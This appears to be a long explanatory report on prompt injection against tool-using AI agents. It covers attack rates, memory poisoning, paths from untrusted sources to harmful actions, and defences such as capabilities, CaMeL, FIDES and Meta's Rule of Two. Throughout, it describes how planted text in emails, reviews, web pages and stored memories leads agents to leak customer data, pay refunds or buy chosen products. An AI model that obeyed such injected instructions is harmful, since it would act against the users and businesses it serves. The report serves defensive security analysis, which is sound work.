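When attacks succeed less often in one setting than in others, the reason may be what the model learned in training. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this explanation for coding. Their coding scenarios began with transcripts from real coding agents, while a language model or a prepared script produced many of the tool results in the other settings. The real transcripts may have looked more like the examples developers use to train models to resist attacks.

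If this is right, the ranking of settings by attack success should vary between models whose developers trained them differently, and it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in computer use, Mythos 5 in the browser and Sonnet 4.5 in coding. This would be hard to explain if each tool carried a fixed level of risk. General ability seems to matter less than training. In the competition, models with higher scores on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, but with only 13 models this could easily be due to chance.

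More training against attacks doesn't necessarily protect a model better. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026), Zorz describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained one copy of it on the first attacker's 7,132 successful attacks and another copy on the second attacker's 4,282.

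The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. It followed the injected instructions in up to 19 of 40 tasks when tested on three unfamiliar kinds of attack, compared with at most 11 for the copy trained on the smaller collection. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers think the extra examples taught the model little because the attackers kept rewording the same few tricks. The samples are small, and simple attacks had already worked in all 40 tasks. Still, the experiment offers one reason why a model could resist attacks well with one tool and poorly with another, even if its developer had collected plenty of attacks for both.

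### Attackers' effort as an explanation

Participants in the Gray Swan competition chose which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Four individuals each discovered one of the five most widely applicable attacks. If several of the best attackers happened to prefer tool use scenarios, the success rate there would rise for reasons unrelated to tools. Dziemian and colleagues checked whether models with more attackers had higher success rates and found no clear connection. This supports the ranking of the models, but the check doesn't cover how the settings rank.

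An attacker's effort can change success rates as much as the setting does. The stronger version of Shade raised attack success against Opus 4.6 from zero to 78.6% of scenarios, and in *Divide and Inject*, revising the fragments raised success in email from under 2% of scenarios to about 70%. The gap between 2.51% for coding and 4.82% for tool use is small by comparison. A fair comparison of tools would give the same attackers the same goals and the same number of attempts with each one. The experiment by Sakib and colleagues comes closest because it placed identical instructions in tool results and tool descriptions. Which placement was more dangerous again depended on the model.

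### The position of the injection

Whether an agent reads a planted instruction depends on when it would call the tool that returns it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured this with 20 short office tasks. Each task came with a sequence of three tools, for example to search for a file, open it and write a note. Rashidi ran each task once for each position of the same planted instruction, first in the first tool result, then in the second, and so on.

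With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of tasks when the instruction was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and never in the fourth or fifth. But when the instruction was in the second result, the agent finished 13 of the 20 tasks without calling the second tool, and it reached the fourth and fifth results only when it made calls beyond those planned for the task. The decline therefore does not by itself show that models become more resistant as a task goes on.

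The picture is less clear if one counts only the runs in which the agent reached the planted text:

| Position of the planted text | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Runs that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 18 | 12 |
| Second result | 7 | 4 |
| Third result | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth result | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth result | 1 | 0 |

Much of the drop is clearly due to what the agent happened to read. The agent may still obey less often when the injection is in a later result, with the rate falling from two thirds to a little over a quarter at the third result, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

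Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted instruction, regardless of its position. However, in nine of the 20 tasks with the instruction in the first tool result, the model answered without calling any tool, so it never saw the instruction. The wording of the planted text also mattered. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain request in the first result worked in five of 20 tasks, while a request that assigned the model a new role worked in 15. Allowing the agent more steps made little difference, since it usually stopped once it had an answer.

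Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That figure comes from an experiment that planted the same number of attacks at every position, in tasks that often ended after one call. Cleaning only the first result would be risky in longer tasks, and an attacker who knew about the rule would plant the text in a later result. Even in these short tasks, the results for files differed from those for calendars. To summarise a report, the agent had to search for it and then open it. Text planted in the opened file succeeded in three of four tasks, compared with two of four for text in the search results.

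Position could therefore make one kind of tool look more dangerous than another even if the model treats their text the same way. The shop's agent starts nearly every task by opening a customer's email, so it will always read what an attacker puts there. It opens a courier's page only if the question is about a parcel, and perhaps not even then if the order database already has the delivery date. The Gray Swan competition and Anthropic's browser test removed this difference by ensuring that the agent always saw the attack. They measure how often an agent obeys what it has read. To estimate its own risk, the shop would also have to count how often its agent reads each source.

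## Why write access raises the stakes

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. If the shop's agent follows one planted instruction in a thousand, the result might be a wrong delivery date or a deleted order history. Which outcomes are possible depends largely on whether the agent has write access, meaning permission to change something outside the conversation by sending, deleting, paying, editing or running code.

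### What counts as a write

A tool call's "changes" can mean the ones it requests or the ones it causes. Web standards use the first meaning. Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that a request is "safe" if the client doesn't ask the server to change anything, even if the server logs the visit. An early version of the standard, which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* reproduces, says nobody can guarantee that fetching a page has no side effects.

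An attacker cares only about the effect. For security purposes, an agent therefore has write access if its choice of call, or of what it puts in the call, can alter something that outlasts the conversation. Five borderline cases show how this differs from a permission labelled "read-only":

| Case | What changes outside the conversation | Does an enforced read-only permission prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
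| Requesting a web page with a customer's phone number in the address | The log of the website's server | No |
| Marking an email as read | The mailbox | Yes |
| Running a database query that calls a function for granting store credit | The customer's balance | Only if the restriction covers such functions |
| Saving a draft that nobody sends | The drafts folder | Yes |
| Giving a false answer that an employee then acts on | Nothing until the employee acts | No |

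The web request writes to the log of the attacker's server, which accepts writes from anyone. The shop's permissions don't prevent this because they protect only the shop's own systems.

If an agent marks an emailed complaint as read, an employee who works through the unread messages would miss it. A draft saved in the mailbox reaches nobody unless it is sent, but the agent may read it in a later session. If the agent only shows the draft in its answer, it saves nothing to the mailbox, so a read-only permission doesn't prevent this.

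When an employee acts on a false answer, they make the change for the attacker. Gong and colleagues included such cases when they generated harmful attacks, but only if someone who acted on the answer in the normal way would end up materially worse off, for example by losing money or granting access to the wrong person. In BrowseSafe++, altering the answer was also the easier goal for attackers.

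So a read-only permission reliably excludes only changes to the systems it covers. It doesn't exclude disclosure or deception.

Some "read-only" labels rule out even less, because nothing enforces them. MCP lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses that these labels are only hints, and that a tool falsely labeled read-only can still delete files. Even accurate labels can mislead. A page fetcher may be correctly labeled as both read-only and in contact with the outside world, and a harness that skips confirmation for every read-only tool would let it send out the phone number.

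### Borrowed authority

If the agent can't write to the shop's systems, a planted instruction can still make it mislead an employee or disclose data, but someone else has to act before an order, a payment or a record changes. An agent with write access can make the change itself, and the shop's systems accept it because the call comes from an authorised account. The attacker can therefore use the employee's permissions without stealing a password.

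*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem in a compiler on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing file. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the fact that the compiler got its authority from two sources, the customer and its own directory, and had no way to indicate which it was using. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have solved this, because somebody would have had to add every new sensitive file to it.

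Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it. When an employee opens a ticket about an order, the shop's harness could likewise give the agent permission to refund only that order. A planted instruction to refund other orders would then fail, even if nobody recognised it as an attack, but an instruction to refund that order could still succeed.

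Rajani, Garg and Rezk's later formal analysis, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, relates the problem to information flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence something it shouldn't. That influence is hard to control in an agent because a stranger's email and an employee's request both affect the model's next tool call.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells security software, but the concern about speed is reasonable. Suppose the shop's agent needs five seconds to issue a £100 refund. If a planted instruction makes it issue refunds one after another, it can pay out £72,000 in an hour. An employee who fell for the same email would probably pay one refund and might ask a colleague before paying a second.

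### Severity, reversibility, reach and discovery

The harm from a write has several dimensions, and a write can be bad on one but mild on another. The next table ranks five actions for the shop from 1 (worst) to 5. It assumes a £100 limit per refund, daily backups, a version history for product pages and a script runner without a sandbox. The ranks are judgements, and they would differ for another business.

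| Action | Severity of the worst case | Difficulty of undoing it | Number of people affected | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 1 | 1 (tied) | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Sending | 2 | 1 (tied) | 2 | 3 |
| Editing | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| Deleting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Paying | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Running code is at least as dangerous as any other action because a script can send, edit, delete and perhaps pay. Sending is hard to undo because nobody can take back a customer list once a recipient has seen it. Deleting the order history is less serious than it sounds because employees would soon notice the missing orders and could restore them from a backup.

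Edits can be easy to reverse but hard to notice. A shop can correct a false safety rating once it knows about it, but the rating looks like any other and may mislead every buyer until then. Late discovery can also make a reversible edit permanent. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and finds an altered record on day 40, it no longer has a clean copy.

Paying ranks low mainly because of the limit. The shop could ask for the money back, but an attacker is unlikely to cooperate.

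MCP's "destructive" label captures only part of the risk of write access, because it separates destructive changes from additive ones. MCP assumes by default that a tool may be destructive, but the maker of an email tool could fairly mark it as non-destructive, since sending an email adds a message and removes nothing. A harness that requires approval only for destructive calls would then require it for a reversible deletion but not for emailing a customer list to an outsider.

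### Who bears the harm

The same injection can also harm different people in different ways. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026), a study of shopping agents, sorts attacks by their victim. For example, a planted review might lead an agent to buy a particular product. The user may be content with it, but a competing seller loses a sale, and the marketplace's rankings become less trustworthy.

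The researchers used a working copy of an online marketplace. Attackers could write only what ordinary participants can write, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The study had 13 kinds of indirect attack, each applied to 12 product categories. The researchers ran every case three times on two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. An attack on the user or a seller counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as completing a purchase. The table gives the average over both models, per attempt:

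| Intended victim | Attack success, NanoBrowser | Attack success, BrowserUse | User's task disrupted, NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted, BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% | 50.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Marketplace | 48.2% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 35.4% |

Attacks on the user disrupted the task least often, so users may have the least reason to notice them. For example, a check that only confirms the agent placed an order would pass even if the attacker had chosen the product.

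The difference in success rate between attacks on users and attacks on sellers is less informative. It is 6 to 10 percentage points, while individual attacks succeeded in anywhere from 0% to 100% of attempts. The average for each group covers only six kinds of attack, and a different six could reverse the order. The researchers' claim that harm to the marketplace is a near-universal by-product follows from their definitions, not their experiments, because they had labelled every attack on a user or seller as harming the marketplace too.

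Agents that the shop doesn't run could harm it. With GPT-5, planted reviews got customers' agents to remove or cancel the intended purchase in 56 to 97% of attempts. Restricting the shop's own agent wouldn't prevent this, but the shop could screen reviews on its site for instructions to agents.

### How planted text persists

An agent can also save the attacker's instruction to its memory, a file or a shared record, which then becomes a new source of the instruction. A later session may read it there after somebody has deleted the original email, and the text then appears to come from the shop itself. Even an agent that can write only to its own memory can therefore store text that will influence it later.

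*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants a copy of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might also leak every later one.

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original entry stays in memory, from propagation, where later sessions create more entries containing the attacker's text. For instance, the agent might forward an invoice and then store a record that it did so. That record makes forwarding look like normal practice, and it would remain even if the original entry were deleted.

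Researchers tested five memory systems by planting text in a single tool result and then giving the agent ordinary tasks. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to each system increased attack success by roughly 2 to 31%.

A memory attack works only if the agent stores the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence later actions.

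In tests that combined all three stages and used a separate program to manage the memory, the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41 to 74% of the later conversations tested. Such a program can save text after the agent has answered, so a check on the agent's own tool calls may miss the write.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stored instruction alters a later decision. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries. After the note is removed, the agent still names the wrong company in a new session, in an otherwise normal summary.

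Across two agents, each tested with two models, stored instructions from outside content determined the agent's later decision in 59 to 76% of attempts. On average, the agent followed the attacker's instructions, completed the user's task and did nothing visibly odd in 56% of attempts. Instructions that corrupted shared documents succeeded about 85% of the time, nearly always without visibly odd behavior, and other people or agents could then read the corrupted documents.

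These rates count only attempts in which the agent had already stored the instruction. The user had also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely, and the researchers gave it a second chance if it stored nothing the first time. A smaller test is more informative because it counted every attempt. A seller's product image contained an instruction to remember to favour the lowest-scoring product. Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured that product in a later session in 40% of attempts, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean.

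In another test, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-5 after four unrelated sessions, down from 70%. These rates again count only cases where the agent had stored the instruction at the start.

The risk also depends on how an agent handles memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found Hermes much easier to poison. Hermes saves memories more freely and puts them in the system prompt at the start of each session. A stranger's text can therefore move from a tool result, which the model should treat as information, to the system prompt, where operators put their instructions.

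Some attacks on memory fail, however. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a standard AgentDojo injection almost always failed against most of the memory agents tested, though it succeeded 92% of the time against one, ExpeL. Text written for memory was harder to detect. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for injections, it caught 85% of those phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as descriptions. A description such as "this supplier's invoices go to the following address" looks like ordinary information that an office assistant should remember.

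Correct memories may offer some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that a Llama model with relevant correct examples in its memory never acted on a planted false identifier, even when it had stored one. With GPT-4o-mini, these examples reduced the injection success rate to 25%. Both models are small and old. The shop's agent would also have few correct examples about a supplier it had never dealt with, and an attacker could choose such a case.

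### When read access is worse

An agent that can read a shop's payment keys and open web pages is more dangerous than one that can only add labels to tickets. EchoLeak showed that an assistant can leak private data without a tool for sending anything. Such a leak can't be undone, just like a sent email, while an employee can correct a wrong label in seconds. A company that removed write permissions first would therefore get some priorities wrong.

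Some models also resist certain harmful writes well. In the shopping study, GPT-5 never posted the user's personal information publicly, and it never placed three separate orders when a planted review said that single orders were getting lost. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash got it to post the information in 28 to 44% of attempts and to place the three orders in 42 to 75%.

But even GPT-5 didn't resist every kind of write. Attacks meant to make it buy the attacker's preferred product succeeded in 83 to 100% of attempts. Purchases and public posts are both writes, but the user had asked for a purchase and not for a post. In a further test, attacks on purchases worked in 71 to 79% of attempts when the attacker's product was in the category the user wanted, and in 28 to 31% when it wasn't.

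An agent's resistance to injection therefore seems to depend more on how far an action departs from the user's task than on whether the action involves writing. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly argues that an injection's security properties depend on the user's authorised task and the surrounding system as well as on the planted text. The shop's refund agent is probably easiest to trick into paying a refund that looks ordinary.

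A filter on incoming text may not catch such a request either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two injection classifiers on pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause, so that one email claimed an authority the other didn't. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the text looks legitimate, the shop has to rely on limits on the agent's actions.

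### Approval, undo periods and caps

Leaving permission out of the user's request does little to limit what an agent can do. In one attack from the shopping study, the full request authorised the agent to complete purchases with the account's saved details, and the attack succeeded in 78% of attempts. Without that authorisation, it still succeeded in 66%, because the agents had access to the checkout. An effective limit has to come from the harness or the payment system.

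One such limit is human approval, where the harness holds a call until a person agrees to it. A good approval request shows what the call would actually do, for example by listing the files it would delete.

People become less careful the more often they have to approve something, an effect called approval fatigue. In the invented example of a shop that receives 20,000 emails a month, the agent would produce a malicious draft only about once every 50 months, so an employee would have to approve roughly a million harmless drafts for each bad one. The Model Context Protocol post reports that developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

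Approval is also least effective against some of the most successful attacks. An employee would probably question a draft that sends the customer list to a stranger, but not a purchase in the right category or an expense summary with one wrong name. Approval is more useful if the shop reserves it for rare and serious actions, such as changing a supplier's bank account, and has the employee check the new number by phone.

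With an undo period, nobody has to inspect each action. The harness can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to a recoverable folder for a month or pay refunds the next morning. Somebody still has to discover the problem in time, so this works well for deletions, which people tend to notice, and poorly for edits that are easy to miss. Holding an email for ten minutes helps only if something raises an alarm in that time, such as a sudden jump in the number of recipients.

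A spending cap can limit losses even if nobody notices the attack. The £100 limit per refund didn't prevent the £72,000 loss, because it applied to each payment separately. A cap of £1,000 a day on total refunds would have kept that day's loss to £1,000, though an attack that went unnoticed for a month could still cost about £30,000. An attacker could also use up the daily allowance and leave genuine customers waiting for their refunds.

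The shop can cap other quantities in the same way, such as email recipients per hour or records changed per day. Caps limit harm that builds up in small amounts, but they do little against a single serious action, because one email can contain the whole customer list and one edit can divert every payment meant for a supplier.

All three controls work poorly for memory. A single false preference is enough to cause harm, so a cap on the number of new entries hardly helps. The effect may appear only after the undo period has ended. An employee asked to approve the entry would see a plausible sentence about a supplier. The harness could instead block the agent from saving memories in any session in which it has read an outsider's text. For the support inbox, that would be nearly every session, so the agent would have to look up the order record to learn that a customer had already complained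 twice about the same parcel.

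## How risk changes when one agent holds several tools

A shop's agent with several tools can read a planted instruction with one tool and carry it out with another. For example, an instruction in an email can lead the agent to open a web page, run a script or pay a refund. Testing the inbox and the browser separately therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do with both.

Three of the shop's five tools return text that strangers can write: the inbox, the browser, and the order database, where customers type their own delivery notes. Suppose each of the five can do something an attacker wants (send an email, request a web page, change an order, run a script or pay a refund). With m sources of planted text and n sinks, which are tools that can take a harmful action, there are up to m × n paths from a source to a sink, so the shop has up to 15. Only three of these paths start and end in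 the same tool, as when an email makes the agent send another email. Someone who reviewed each tool separately would miss the other 12.

If an agent has m sources and n sinks, a new tool that is both can add as many as m + n + 1 paths. If the shop also connected its agent to a customer chat, the total could rise by nine, to 24. Risk can therefore jump when a company adds a tool that seems no worse than the ones it already has. The number of paths doesn't measure that risk, because the harness may block some paths and others lead to nothing worth stealing.

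Willison (2025) describes an attack of this kind on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The security company PromptArmor showed that an instruction hidden in tiny type in an online integration guide could make Antigravity's agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The agent then sent them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser.

### The lethal trifecta

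An attacker who wants to steal data needs a source, a sink and something worth taking. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together make an agent vulnerable to such theft:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images controlled by an attacker to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

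Willison counts any way of making a web request as meeting the last condition, including loading an image (as in EchoLeak) or giving the user a link to click.

As in the Supabase demonstration, one connector can meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP connector could read strangers' public issues and the user's private repositories, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read. When researchers find such a leak in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the channel that sends data out. No vendor can do this for a user who has connected tools from several companies, so Willison advises these users to avoid combining the three conditions.

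Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions. "Easily" is too strong for the best current models, since attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only 0.2% of single attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. The conditions are still useful because they don't depend on how well a model resists attacks. Willison also distrusts filters sold as a substitute for avoiding these conditions, because stopping only 95% of attacks is unacceptable in web security. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he cites a supporting study in which 14 researchers used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

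### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If an agent reads a stranger's email and can pay refunds but has no access to private data, it doesn't meet all three conditions, yet an attacker can still take the shop's money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

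- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The main difference is that Willison's third condition includes only communication, while Meta's [C] also includes changing state, for example by editing a record or making a payment. Meta's second property is also broader, because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data.

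If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta wants the agent supervised through human approval or another reliable check. A new session removes planted text only if the agent hasn't saved that text to memory.

Meta uses an email assistant to show how a developer can remove each property. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could work in a test environment without sensitive data, which removes [B]. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which removes [C]. The shop can't filter its support inbox by sender, so only the other two options remain.

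An agent's permissions can also change during a session. The agent could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted instruction would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. This loss has to be permanent, because an agent that regained communication after reading private data could leak it. Since [C] also includes changing state, the agent would have to lose its write access too.

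Willison liked the rule but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state. He pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data ([B]). Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

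Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the properties overlap. If the refund API is a sensitive system, any agent that can pay refunds has both [B] and [C], and one email from a customer adds [A]. So for tools that can change something important, the shop must either keep strangers' text away from the agent or supervise it.

The next table applies both tests to four possible set-ups for the shop.

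| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Meta's properties | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's email and pay refunds, without private data | Incomplete | A, B, C | Undeserved refunds |
| Read emails and all orders, then show an employee its answer | Incomplete | A, B | A false answer that the employee acts on |
| Browse the web in a sandbox without private data | Incomplete | A, C | Spam sent through web forms, or a false answer |
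| Read emails and all orders, and email anyone | Complete | A, B, C | A leaked customer list |

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent "lower consequence" outcomes such as misinformation in an agent's answer, though a false safety rating for a battery could be serious. Meta also warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance if a user blindly approves a warning. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

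### The price of a new path

Both tests give yes-or-no answers, so they can't show how much a new path costs. For that, take a smaller shop than before, with assumed figures. It receives 2,000 emails a month, one in 1,000 carries an aimed injection, and the agent obeys 0.5% of those:

2,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.005 = 0.01 hijacks a month

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being hijacked each month, or about one hijack every eight years. If the worst it can do is pay one refund, capped at $500, the expected loss is $5 a month. If it can leak the order database, and a leak would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a month.

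Now suppose the agent can pay that one refund and read the whole order database, but can't send anything out, because employees check and send its drafts. The worst case is still the $500 refund, assuming the employees make no mistakes. The shop then adds a browser for tracking parcels. If the agent reads 1,000 pages a month, one in 10,000 pages carries an aimed injection, and the agent again obeys 0.5% of these injections, the browser adds only 0.0005 hijacks a month. But a hijacked agent can now leak customer data by putting it in the addresses of the pages it requests, so the worst case rises to $200,000.

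| Path to the worst available action | Hijacks a month | Loss per hijack | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to refund, before the browser | 0.01 | $500 | $5 |
| Email to page request, with the browser | 0.01 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Web page to page request, with the browser | 0.0005 | $200,000 | $100 |

Adding the browser raises the expected loss from $5 to $2,100 a month. An estimate based only on the pages the browser reads would be $100. The other $2,000 comes from emails the agent was already reading, because an instruction in one of them can now make the agent leak the database.

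A model ten times as resistant to injections would reduce the $2,100 to $210. A harness that stopped the agent from sending any data in page addresses would reduce it to $5.25, because the worst outcome would again be a refund. In practice, such a restriction would probably still leave a small leak.

The monthly average also understates the risk. With the browser and no such restriction, the shop has about a 12% chance each year of at least one hijack, and a hijack could cost $200,000.

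### Separating reading from acting

A company can try to break the path from source to sink by giving each to a different agent, but planted text can still pass from one agent to the other, as it did between Gemini's specialised agents.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built MultiAgentDojo, an extension of the AgentDojo benchmark, to test systems in which a central agent gives tasks to specialised ones. Without any further defence, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases. Dividing the tools among several agents therefore doesn't reliably prevent an injection that arrives through one tool from affecting how another is used.

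*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which separates reading from acting more strictly. CaMeL builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, which uses a privileged model and a quarantined model.

### One task in CaMeL

In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The researchers divided this task among three agents, but a single CaMeL agent could handle it as follows:

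1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen anything from the database.
2. It writes a short program that fixes the order of the actions. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
rows = query_database("all job applicants")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", rows)
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the result under the name "rows". It tags the data with its source and with the people allowed to read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up project, calls these tags "Sources" and "Readers".
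4. The quarantined model reads the rows, including the planted instruction, and writes a summary. Even if it obeys the instruction, it can't send an email, because it has no tools and the program has no line for sending one.
5. The interpreter stores the summary with tags based on those of the rows. The privileged model doesn't see the summary either.
6. Before sending the Slack message, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policy. If Julie may read the applicants' data, it sends the summary.

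A program can also contain alternatives, for example to send one message if there are applicants and another if there are none. Planted text may influence which alternative the interpreter runs, but it can't add a new one.

The tags matter when part of an action comes from outside data. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the recruiter named in the database. An attacker could replace the recruiter's address with their own without changing the program. The privileged model wouldn't detect the change, but the interpreter could block the summary because the new recipient isn't allowed to read it. This works only if someone has set a policy for who may read the data.

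The fixed program and the tags do not ensure that the summary is accurate. The planted text could still cause the quarantined model to write an unfairly favorable summary of one applicant, and Julie would receive it in a permitted message.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest" and say CaMeL is much more secure than tool filtering or prompts that mark outside text. One of those colleagues, Ilia Shumailov, helped develop CaMeL.

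Their own experiment showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. They gave the Slack task to a central agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. The central and database agents followed the same programs with and without the attack. But the central agent then included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole text as a request from its user and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

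Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They fixed it with multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and outside data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. These are the attack success rates on MultiAgentDojo:

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

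Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, though it doesn't guarantee the security of the whole system. The researchers hadn't set any policies on who may receive data, so this protection came only from separating planning from reading. Agents completed fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### Permissions that shrink

CaMeL works best when the privileged model can plan a task in advance. Another approach lets the agent decide each step as it goes, but removes some of its permissions once it has read untrusted text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind developed at Microsoft.

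FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

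The harness checks these labels before each tool call. It can require that nothing untrusted has influenced a consequential action, such as a payment. It can also require that everyone who would receive a piece of information is allowed to read it. The model can't override either check, because ordinary software compares the labels.

Labels and checks alone would make the shop's agent much less useful, because it could no longer pay a refund after opening a customer's email at the start of a task. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. For example, if an employee asks the agent to copy three emails into a Slack message, the planning model doesn't need to read them.

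Some tasks require a decision based on the text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The design works as follows:

1. The harness stores the emails in a variable.
2. A quarantined model reads them and may answer only yes or no.
3. The planning model sees that answer. If it is yes, the planning model asks the quarantined model to extract the date and the participants into another variable.
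4. The harness puts these details into the calendar call without showing them to the planning model.

A stranger's email can therefore change the plan only by flipping a yes-or-no answer, though it can still lead to a false appointment.

### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a static attack, using a version that didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to types such as yes or no. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without checks before tool calls, and never against FIDES with the checks. The 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model could still choose to read an untrusted variable.

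The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers ruled them out after reviewing each case. They excluded actions that their policies allowed, such as some Slack messages without links. They also excluded attacks that only altered text, so a false answer could still get through.

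The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent with labels and checks but without FIDES's variables.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

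Average completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 42% with labels and checks alone, and to 50% with FIDES. Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest, but these figures don't support that description. In Travel, unlike the other environments, the checks did little harm because many tools were allowed to run after the agent had read untrusted text, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

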